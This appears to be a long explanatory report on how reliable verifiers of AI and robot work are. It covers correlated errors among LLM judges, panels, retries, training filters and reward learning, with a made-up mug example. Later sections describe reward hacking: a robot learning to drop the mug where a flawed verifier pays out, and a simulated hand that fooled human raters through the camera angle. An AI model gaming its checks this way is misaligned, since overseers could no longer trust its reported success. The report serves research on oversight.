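If models favour their own errors, a different model could do the checking, but how much this helps depends on how much the two models differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

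Comparing agreement with random choice reveals little, because a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models agreed more often on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the team accounted for company and architecture. Using models from two companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. One model from Google and one from Writer, which sells AI to businesses, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the team knew of no public link between them.

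Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same answer. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. Models more accurate than the judge got lower scores than they deserved, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

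In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are after subtracting the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Nine models then judged free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had been more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two models are closely related.

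The team also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even among pairs from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

Newer models that judge agents' work seem to share fewer of their errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The average overlap was 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, lower than the 0.28 that Navasardyan and colleagues found between judges of robot recordings.

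These low overlaps are compatible with the 60% found by Kim and colleagues. Their figure is how often two models' wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong, while the overlap is how often two models fail on the same item. Two models could rarely fail together and still give the same wrong answer whenever they did.

Neither number measures how often a verifier catches the actor's errors. Three verifiers might disagree on most cases and still all accept the sugar bowl. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring how often a verifier accepts the errors a particular actor makes, because a verifier with good overall accuracy can still accept those errors at a high rate. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical treatment of repeated checks, warns against testing on invented errors or another system's errors, because a verifier can be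 excellent at catching those and still miss the ones its own actor tends to make.

#### Better actors make errors that are harder to catch

A verifier can also become less useful when the actor improves. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same company, so their similarity may explain part of the drop. But the same trend appeared for nearly all the verifiers, and it also appeared in tests of knowledge and logical reasoning.

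Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of errors strong models make. Weaker models contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A stronger model might overlook one case early on and then reason correctly from there, so the whole solution looks sound. Something similar could happen with robots. A less capable robot might drop the mug on the floor, where almost any verifier would notice it. A more capable one might leave the mug in the drawer with its handle slightly too high, so the drawer stops a centimetre short of closing, which a verifier could more easily miss.

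*Hard2Verify* found a similar pattern in models checking their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in solutions by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so many of them were probably just hard to find, and the result may not reflect self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4 made the most errors, and they were the easiest to catch.

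The verifier's ability also mattered. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers, and the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps, while Llama-3.3-70B had 54.3%. A weak verifier unrelated to the system it checks may therefore catch fewer errors than a strong model checking itself.

Shared training can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears when the verifier isn't a model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that fixed sets of software tests wrongly passed a larger share of faulty programs when a stronger model had written the programs. The stronger model's remaining faults were more often ones the tests didn't cover. The study recommends measuring a verifier again whenever the actor changes. For example, a household robot's success detector could become less reliable after an update to the robot's movements,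 even if the detector stays the same.

### Signs of error inside the model

Some evidence suggests that models can recognise their own errors better than this implies. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. Accuracy rose from 75.5% for the first answers to 79.2% for the second, without outside help.

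The researchers tested whether the model's internal activity could predict these verdicts. They recorded the activity at the line break immediately after the answer, before the model had processed the instruction to check it. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the verdict from this activity. Among wrong answers, the probe scored 0.958 at predicting which ones the model would later flag. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen flagged answer above a randomly chosen unflagged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best prediction from the model's stated confidence and word probabilities scored 0.715.

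The probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answer were no use for this on their own. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates an answer partly separately from producing it, much as a person might fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong. To test whether the activity at the line break affects the verdict, they corrupted the model's information about the answer and then restored that activity. The model's ability to detect errors recovered. The main findings also held for a smaller Qwen model and for a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

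But the probe mostly predicts what the model will conclude, not whether the answer is correct. A probe that predicted the verdicts perfectly would still accept the same 68% of wrong answers. The probe came closer to predicting correctness on wrong answers that the model went on to change. It predicted which changes would produce a correct answer with a score of 0.614. That is better than the model's stated confidence and word probabilities, which did no better than guessing, but too weak to rely on for a single answer.

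The model was also worse at detecting its own errors than wrong answers supplied by the team. The gap was largest when the supplied answers had nothing to do with the question, and smaller when they were plausible. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that models prefer their own errors, though a model's own errors may just be more plausible than the supplied ones.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest monitoring this activity so that a model tries to correct itself only when it is likely to succeed. This might help a robot whose model has confused a mug with a sugar bowl but has enough information to tell them apart.

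## How much does a check add when its errors are shared?

A "done" from a household robot is only useful if the job is more likely to be good after that verdict than before it. The gain depends on three rates: the share of attempts that succeed (p), the false rejection rate (r) and the false acceptance rate (a). Of all attempts, the verifier correctly accepts a share p(1 − r) and wrongly accepts a share (1 − p)a, so the chance that accepted work is good is

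P(good | accepted) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose the robot tries the mug task 2,000 times, with p = 0.70 and r = 0.10. All the mug rates are made up for illustration. The robot succeeds 1,400 times, and the verifier accepts 1,260 of those successes. How reliable a "done" is then depends on how many of the 600 failures the verifier also accepts.

| False acceptance rate | Accepted successes | Accepted failures | Chance that accepted work is good |
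|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1,260 | 216 | 85% |
| 0.71 | 1,260 | 426 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 1,260 | 540 | 70% |

With a = 0.90, the verdict carries no information. The verifier accepts 90% of successes and 90% of failures, so 70% of accepted attempts are successes, the same as before the check. Of the 200 attempts it marks "not done", 140 are successes, which is also 70%.

In the odds form of the same formula, acceptance multiplies the odds that a job is good by (1 − r)/a. This factor is 2.5 when a = 0.36, about 1.3 when a = 0.71 and 1 when a = 0.90.

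### Visible and hidden failures

A single false acceptance rate can combine failures that the verifier easily catches with failures that it usually misses. Suppose that in half of the 600 failures, the mug is on the floor. The verifier easily sees it there and accepts only 5% of these failures. In the other half, the robot has put a white sugar bowl in the drawer. The verifier tends to mistake the bowl for the mug, as the robot did, and accepts 67% of these failures. The average is 36%, as in the first row of the table.

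The verifier then accepts 15 visible failures and 201 hidden ones. Hidden failures are half of all failures but 93% of the accepted ones (201 out of 216). Halving the acceptance rate for visible failures would raise the chance that accepted work is good only from 85.4% to 85.8%, while halving it for hidden failures would raise that chance to 91.6%.

### Retrying until the verifier accepts

A robot can also respond to every "not done" by trying again. Each attempt has a probability A = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a of acceptance, or 0.738 with the numbers above. The robot can finish with a good job on the first attempt, on the second after one rejection, and so on:

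p(1 − r) × [1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …] = p(1 − r) / A

The original formula applies again, so retrying raises the share of finished jobs that are good from 70% to 85%, with an average of about 1.4 attempts per job. However, a "done" on the fourth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one on the first.

The calculation assumes attempts are independent, so a failed attempt doesn't change the chances on the next one. That may be reasonable if a wet handle slipped out of the gripper, but it is less so if the robot picked up the sugar bowl, because it will probably pick up the same bowl again. The table compares assumptions about which failures recur, with the verifier judging each attempt afresh.

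| Procedure | Good job | Visible failure | Hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Retry until accepted, attempts independent | 85.4% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Retry until accepted, hidden failures recur | 84.0% | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Retry until accepted, all outcomes recur | 70% | 15% | 15% |

Even with independent attempts, retrying removes nearly all the failures the verifier detects and hardly any of those it misses. If the robot confuses the bowl with the mug every time in 15% of kitchens, all of those kitchens end up with an accepted failure. The verifier may reject the bowl once or twice, but the robot keeps presenting it until the verifier accepts it.

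If every retry has the same outcome as the first attempt, retrying only gives the verifier more chances to accept a failure. With up to three attempts, 81% of accepted jobs are good, compared with 85% for a single attempt. If the verifier also repeats its verdict, the extra attempts change nothing.

### Adding a second verifier

The owner might instead add a second verifier and have the robot stop only when both accept. If each one accepts a share a of failures, and their mistakes are independent, both accept a share a². Otherwise the result depends on ρ, the correlation between their verdicts on failures, which is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if the verifiers always accept the same failures. By the definition of correlation, ρ = [P(both accept) − a²] / [a(1 − a)], which rearranges to

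P(both accept a failure) = a² + ρa(1 − a)

If each verifier accepts 36% of failures (a = 0.36), both accept 13% of them when ρ = 0 and 36% when ρ = 1. A correlation in between can arise when some failures are visible and others are hidden. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, each verifier accepts 5% of visible failures and 67% of hidden ones, and their verdicts are independent within each kind. Both then accept 0.25% of visible failures and 44.9% of hidden ones, or 22.6% overall. This gives ρ = 0.42, although neither verifier copied the other.

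If the two verifiers' false rejections are also independent, both accept 81% of successes. Accepted work is then good 89% of the time, compared with 85% for one verifier and 94% for two whose false acceptances are independent. The second verifier therefore adds four percentage points, but it also raises false rejections from 10% to 19%.

A majority vote among three such verifiers accepts about 226 of 600 failures, ten more than a single verifier. It accepts fewer visible failures (0.7% instead of 5%) but more hidden ones (75% instead of 67%), because most of the voters are likely to be wrong about the sugar bowl. The vote also rejects fewer successes, so the chance that accepted work is good rises slightly, to 86%. This may partly explain why the three-model vote in FailBench gained so little over the best single model.

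### How many judges is a panel worth?

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of redundancy. The average of k independent errors varies 1/k times as much as a single error. With correlation ρ between each pair, it varies [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k times as much, so the panel is worth only this many independent judges:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

As the number of judges k grows, the equivalent number of independent judges n approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.42, two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that number above 2.4.

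Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

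Even unanimous verdicts were wrong more often than independent errors would predict. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges even on the less ambiguous sentence pairs, where at least 80% of the people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the panel's value to 1.94 judges. In each of the three most similar pairs of judges, the two models came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Its ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones.

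None of these panels judged robots, and the effective number can't show which errors the judges share. It is an average over all cases, and *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that such averages can miss evidence that helps in only a few cases. If a weight sensor usually agreed with the camera but disagreed whenever the sugar bowl was in the drawer, it could add little to the effective number and still catch most of the false acceptances.

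#### Eight answers, one verifier

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, applied the same formula to something closer to retrying. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, attempted each of 24,998 maths problems eight times, and a rule-based verifier compared the final answers with an answer key. The correlation between the verifier's errors within a group of eight was 0.530, so each group carried about as much information as 1.7 independent samples (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530)).

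The correlation varied widely with the form of the answer, from close to zero for answers with units to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. For example, if the answer key has 1/√2 and the model keeps writing √2/2, a program that can't recognise the two as equal will reject all eight correct answers. Running the same check on more attempts would repeat the error.

Xin calculated the correlation from the program's verdicts and the answer key, without human labels, and didn't separate the effect of answer form from that of problem difficulty. Eight attempts at a hard problem can have similar results for reasons unrelated to how the answers were written. The 1.7 therefore describes the combined dependence within these groups and doesn't apply to every set of eight attempts, especially at a physical task such as putting away a mug.

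### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs every version on the same input and uses the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in 1,000 runs, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The students worked separately from one specification for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that a common set wouldn't filter out common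 faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 shared failures.

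In one pair, a program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. The correlation is only about 0.22, but when failures are rare, a² is tiny and nearly all joint failures come from the term ρa(1 − a). A modest correlation therefore multiplies the rate of joint failures by much more for two excellent verifiers than for two mediocre ones.

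The students made similar mistakes without talking to one another. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding, not to the specification.

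#### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why independent work doesn't guarantee independent failures. They imagined a population of programmers who might write the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of that population whose program would fail on it. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

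P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but they land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. The same formula gives the correlation of 0.42 between the two mug verifiers, where ρ is the variance divided by a(1 − a). Visible failures are the easy inputs, and hidden failures are the hard ones.

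Redundancy can still be worthwhile. In a made-up example, Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. A vote among five reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would be enough with independent failures. And if more than half the population of programs fails on some inputs, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on them, as happened with the three votes on the sugar bowl.

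### The case for diverse versions

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment wasn't a proper test of the method because it used students, a small program and too little testing. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than those in an earlier experiment by their critics. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method closer to the one their critics favoured, whose results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

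The critics cited another study, in which identical faults were rare. But Knight and Leveson pointed out that programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and that the study hadn't tested whether failures were independent. Similarly, one verifier may accept the sugar bowl because of its colour and another because of its shape, and the owner gets the same wrong verdict from both.

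In Knight and Leveson's data, a vote among three programs failed about 18 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. Knight and Leveson never claimed that diverse versions were useless. Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, reanalysed the same data and suggested that several average versions may well be better than one good one.

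Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, found more support for this view in later experiments. A vote among three programs failed about four times less often than a single program in the NASA study, and about 13 times less often in a study with stricter controls on specification and testing. He also argues that the missile problem may be close to a worst case. Its specification combined many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. That happens on the same inputs in every version, so programs can fail together even if their errors are unrelated.

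*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Groups of three programs were again more reliable on average than single programs. This doesn't show that the agents' errors are independent, though, since Knight and Leveson's programs also showed an average gain.

Diverse program versions can even fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop describes Littlewood and Miller's refinement of Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which different development methods make different inputs hard to handle correctly. He also gives an example from a nuclear reactor protection project, where one faulty program's wrong outputs were always 1 and another's were always 0, so at least one of the two was always right.

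The equivalent for the mug would be a weight sensor under the drawer. Suppose it accepts 50% of the visible failures, because some of them now involve a drawer left open with the mug inside, but only 10% of the hidden ones, because the sugar bowl and the mug differ in weight. Its overall false acceptance rate is 30%, not much better than the camera's 36%. But only 4.6% of failures pass both the camera and the sensor, compared with 10.8% if their errors were independent. If the sensor also rejects 10% of successes, independently of the camera, the chance that work accepted by both is good rises to 98%, compared with 89% when the second check is a camera model with the same weakness as the first.

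## What happens when a wrong verdict is acted on?

A false acceptance ends the job without fixing the failure. If the mug has rolled behind the cabinet and the verifier accepts the closed drawer as evidence that the mug is inside, the robot reports success and moves on to the next chore. Neither the owner nor the robot has a reason to look for the mug, and the robot now plans as if the mug were in the drawer. When the owner asks for coffee that evening, the robot opens the drawer, finds no mug and may conclude that someone took it. By then, it is hard to trace the problem back to the verdict.

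A false acceptance in the middle of a task may be discovered sooner. If a robot that checks every step wrongly accepts its grasp of a mug, it will next try to lift the mug, and the new images will show the mug still on the counter. But in a system like Hancock and colleagues', where the list of steps is fixed, the robot then repeats the lift with an empty gripper instead of retrying the grasp, so it can't correct the failure.

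A false rejection makes the robot redo finished work. It opens the drawer, takes the mug out and puts it back, and could drop it each time. If the cause of the error is permanent, the verifier will reject every attempt, as when it has to see the mug but the drawer is closed. Without a limit on attempts, the robot would keep trying until its battery ran out. With a limit, it stops and reports a failure that never happened. That is annoying, but the owner can open the drawer and see the mistake, so owners will probably notice a larger share of false rejections than of false acceptances.

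Whether a robot gains from acting on its verdicts depends on how often it repairs failures and how often it spoils good work. As before, p is the share of attempts that succeed, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate. If the robot repairs a rejected failure with probability f and spoils a rejected success with probability s, its success rate changes by

change = (1 − p)(1 − a)f − p·r·s

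A more skilled robot has fewer failures to fix and more successes that it could ruin by acting on a wrong verdict. A verifier that helps an unskilled robot can therefore make a skilled one perform worse.

### Adding a verifier to a working robot

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) added verifiers to 3D-LOTUS++, a system in which a language model divides an instruction into steps and a separate policy carries them out. A verifier checks the plan before the robot moves, then compares images from before and after each step. If it detects a failure, the system uses the verifier's written explanation to replan or try again, up to three times.

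The team compared three versions of InternVL3-8B, a general vision-language model. They used one as released and trained the other two on their own collection of correct and faulty plans and steps. One of the trained versions, Guardian, wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. It later appeared in FailBench.

Over ten simulated tasks, with 100 attempts at each, the average success rate was 45% without a verifier, 49% with the untrained verifier, 51% with the version trained without reasoning and 54% with Guardian. Guardian raised the success rate from 54% to 75% for opening a top drawer, but only from 85% to 89% for lifting a black block. At 85% per attempt, four independent attempts with a perfect verifier would have lifted the block more than 99% of the time. The robot may have failed the same way on each retry or started its retries from a worse position, or the verifier may have accepted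 some failures. The success rates don't show which of these happened.

The team then tested a real robot arm on three tasks, with 20 attempts under normal conditions and 20 in which a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one. Each cell shows successes under normal conditions, then with interference.

| Verifier | Putting food in a box | Arranging fruit on plates | Stacking cups | All tasks, out of 60 |
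|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 / 4 | 10 / 3 | 9 / 2 | 34 / 9 |
| Untrained | 12 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 6 | 28 / 25 |
| Trained, no reasoning | 17 / 13 | 14 / 12 | 10 / 8 | 41 / 33 |
| Guardian | 18 / 15 | 14 / 12 | 12 / 11 | 44 / 38 |

The untrained verifier lowered the number of successes from 34 to 28 under normal conditions but raised it from 9 to 25 when a person interfered. The formula would predict this for a verifier that makes many errors of both kinds, because the undisturbed robot had more successful attempts that a wrong verdict could ruin. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. A drop of six in 60 attempts could be due to chance, although successes fell on all three tasks. Andrade and colleagues had also found that an ordinary verifier lowered an agent's success rate on their simulated tool-hanging task.

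Guardian helped in every column, which is surprising because in FailBench it did slightly worse than its starting model on other teams' recordings. It may have helped here because its training suited this robot system. The team had compared the failures it manufactured with real ones by 3D-LOTUS++ and found a similar mix.

### Breaking answers that were right

When a model corrects its work repeatedly, a false rejection can do harm in any round. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, testing eight open language models on maths, science and common-sense questions. Each model wrote a solution one step at a time, then judged its own answer. If it rejected the answer, it identified the first wrong step and resumed from just before it. The loop ended when the model accepted an answer, rejected one without finding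 a wrong step, or ran out of rounds.

The team also had the models judge each answer nine times and tried three rules for combining the verdicts. The percentages are averages over the rounds of correction.

| When the model tries again | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict is "wrong" | 33.1% | 31.7% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
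| Any of nine verdicts is "wrong" | 69.1% | 5.4% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine are "wrong" | 30.1% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine are "wrong" | 5.4% | 65.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Under every rule, the share of right answers that the models broke was larger than the share of wrong answers they fixed. The effect on accuracy also depends on how many answers were right at the start. With a single verdict, a model that started with 70 right answers out of 100 would break about 7.6 and fix about 1.9, ending with about 64. By the same averages, the loop would help only a model that started with fewer than about 36 right answers.

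The models' verdicts were the main problem. When an outside check told the models which answers were wrong, the same procedure produced gains of 20 to 40%. Without that check, the models became worse at recognising right answers in later rounds, perhaps partly because the easily recognised ones had already left the loop.

Samanta and colleagues found that most of the damage came from two of the three ways the loop could end. The loop broke 51% of answers when the model rejected an answer but couldn't find a wrong step, 77% when it ran out of rounds, and 2.5% when the model accepted an answer. The team therefore had the model return its first answer in the first two cases. With that rule, correction produced a net gain in nearly every round.

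Neither this study nor *Verification Mirage*, whose five-round loop also lowered accuracy, involved robots. But a false rejection is probably harder to undo for a robot than for a language model, which can return its first answer because the text still exists. A robot that has taken a mug out of the drawer and dropped it can't go back to its first attempt.

### When failures become training data

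Some developers use verdicts to choose which attempts a new model will learn from. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained web agents on recordings of tasks, most of them carried out by an agent built on GPT-5.4. A recording entered the training data only if it passed three verifiers. One checked whether the task was done correctly, another looked for wasted steps, and the third checked whether the agent had asked the user before doing anything irreversible that it didn't already have permission to do.

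On live websites, Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier judged correctness by scoring each recording against a rubric, a list of requirements that can be checked separately. The team also built six imitation websites, where a program could compare the database before and after a task. A language model then judged whether the intended changes, and no others, had been made. Awadallah and colleagues report that these verdicts contained fewer errors than the Universal Verifier's, and they prefer imitation sites for tasks that can run there. Even so, 60% of the training examples were recordings from ordinary websites, while about an eighth came from the imitation sites.

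A model trained by imitation copies whatever the recordings contain. In the made-up example of 2,000 mug attempts, the verifier accepted 1,260 successes, 15 visible failures and 201 attempts that put a white sugar bowl in the drawer. A robot trained on the accepted recordings will rarely drop the mug, because the verifier caught nearly all of those failures. But it will also train on 201 examples of putting away the sugar bowl when asked to put away the mug.

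False rejections remove 140 useful recordings in this example. If the verifier rejects successes at random, the loss hardly matters. But if it tends to reject dark mugs because it can't detect them against the drawer, the next robot will get very little practice with dark mugs.

Developers can repeat this process, using each new robot's recordings to train the next. The table compares the verifier above, which accepts 67% of the sugar-bowl attempts, with one that accepts 95%. Both accept 90% of successes and 5% of visible failures. The table assumes that each robot reproduces exactly the mix of behaviour in its training data.

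| Robot | Bowl accepted 67%: good jobs | Bowl accepted 67%: "done" verdicts | Bowl accepted 95%: good jobs | Bowl accepted 95%: "done" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Second | 85.4% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Third | 89.3% | 87.5% | 80.7% | 90.9% |
| Fourth | 91.9% | 88.1% | 79.9% | 91.0% |

With the first verifier, the robots keep improving even though it accepts most of the sugar-bowl failures. It accepts successes at a higher rate, so successes make up a growing share of the data. With the second verifier, the robots improve at first as the dropped mugs disappear, then slowly get worse while the share of "done" verdicts keeps rising. After enough rounds, the robots would put away almost nothing but sugar bowls, and the verifier would accept 95% of their work.

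A filter can be useful even if its average false acceptance rate is high. It is dangerous when it accepts a particular kind of failure at a higher rate than it accepts real successes.

### When the verdict is the reward

Reinforcement learning also favours failures that the verifier wrongly accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of real successes but every attempt that drops the mug behind the cabinet. A robot that always puts the mug away correctly earns an average reward of 0.90, while one that always drops it behind the cabinet earns 1.00. Training can therefore teach the robot to drop the mug there, even if the robot knows nothing about the verifier and has no intention to deceive anyone.

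Filtering can only select from attempts a robot has already made. A robot that learns from rewards also explores, so it can find failures the verifier's developers never tested for.

In 2017, OpenAI described an early case in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object using the judgements of people who watched it through a camera. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people didn't catch this because a real grasp and a false one looked alike from that angle.

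Wan and colleagues argue that a verifier used as a reward needs more than good average accuracy, because a single kind of failure that it scores highly can make it unusable. An error rate measured before training can also become out of date, because training moves the robot towards attempts that the verifier judges wrongly. Researchers have measured how far they can train language models against a learned reward before real performance starts to fall, but Wan and colleagues found that this question was still largely unstudied for robots. It's therefore unclear how quickly a household robot would find failures that its verifier scores highly, or how often it would do so with a good verifier.

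### Practising with a learned judge

Training with a learned judge can also work very well. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method Physical Intelligence used to improve a robot's laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. A person first labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The team then uses these labels to train a separate model to predict, from the robot's camera images, how many steps remain until the task is finished. The model gives failed attempts a very low value.

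These predictions let the team judge individual movements within an attempt. The *advantage* of a movement compares the prediction before it with the prediction N steps later:

advantage = rewards over N steps + later value − earlier value

The robot loses one point per step, and a state's value is the negative of the predicted number of remaining steps. If the model predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 300, the advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = +50, which means the robot is 50 steps further along than expected.

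The robot learns from all its recordings, including failures, and a text label marks each movement's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot later performs a task, it receives the positive label and produces movements like those that went better than expected.

On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after it had trained on demonstrations of the task but before it learned from its own practice. People judged the attempts used to calculate the success rates, so the improvement isn't just in the learned judge's scores.

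In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led it to fold the shirt the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. It learned this without further demonstrations or anyone correcting its movements, but it still depended on labels for success and failure.

RECAP also relied on people to reset the scene between attempts and, in some attempts, to take over the controls and correct mistakes. For box assembly, each round included 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. Training treated every human correction as a positive example. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that, for these reasons, the system is not fully autonomous.

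The human labels probably also helped prevent the problem with the sugar bowl. After each round, the team retrained the judge on all the labelled attempts so far. If the robot had found a way to fool the judge in one round, people would have labelled those attempts as failures before the next round began. The judge and the robot's policy both started from versions of Google's Gemma 3 model, so they could make some of the same errors. But the labels gave the judge information from outside both models.

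RECAP is therefore strong evidence that a learned judge can help a robot learn from practice when people decide which attempts succeeded. When Lee and colleagues replaced a person's scores with RoboReward's, their robot still improved, but by less.

### Scoring robots without a person watching

Verdicts can also affect which robot a developer chooses. One published comparison of OpenVLA, a general-purpose policy, with its competitors took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human labour. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that runs such tests around the clock. A developer submits a policy, and the system tries the task with a robot arm, judges the result, resets the scene and starts again.

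The success detector is a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 1,000 images of the particular scene, paired with questions such as "Is the drawer open?" Collecting the images takes less than ten minutes. A separate policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, resets the scene, and a second detector checks whether the reset worked. If repeated resets fail, the system calls a person.

AutoEval ran about 500 attempts per day with three human interventions, which reduced supervision time by more than 99%. Its results closely matched those of human-run tests. That agreement is much better than FailBench would suggest for a camera-based detector, but the conditions were much easier. Each detector judged one task in one scene, using the same fixed camera that had supplied its training images, so a household robot would need such training for every drawer.

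More attempts make the scores more precise. For a robot that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about seven percentage points after 50 attempts and two after 500. But more attempts don't correct for a detector that consistently makes the same mistake.

A wrong verdict about a reset can also affect the next test. Suppose the task is to close a drawer, and the system wrongly accepts a reset that left the drawer closed. If the next policy does nothing, it still gets credit for success, because the success detector correctly registers that the drawer is closed. Wrongly rejecting a reset is less serious, because the arm just tries the reset again or calls for help.

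A detector can even rank the worse of two robots higher if they fail in different ways. Suppose the original mug verifier is used to compare two robots. Robot A succeeds 70% of the time and puts the sugar bowl away whenever it fails. Robot B succeeds 75% of the time and drops the mug whenever it fails. The verifier would score A at 83% and B at 69%, so a developer who relied on those scores would choose the worse robot.

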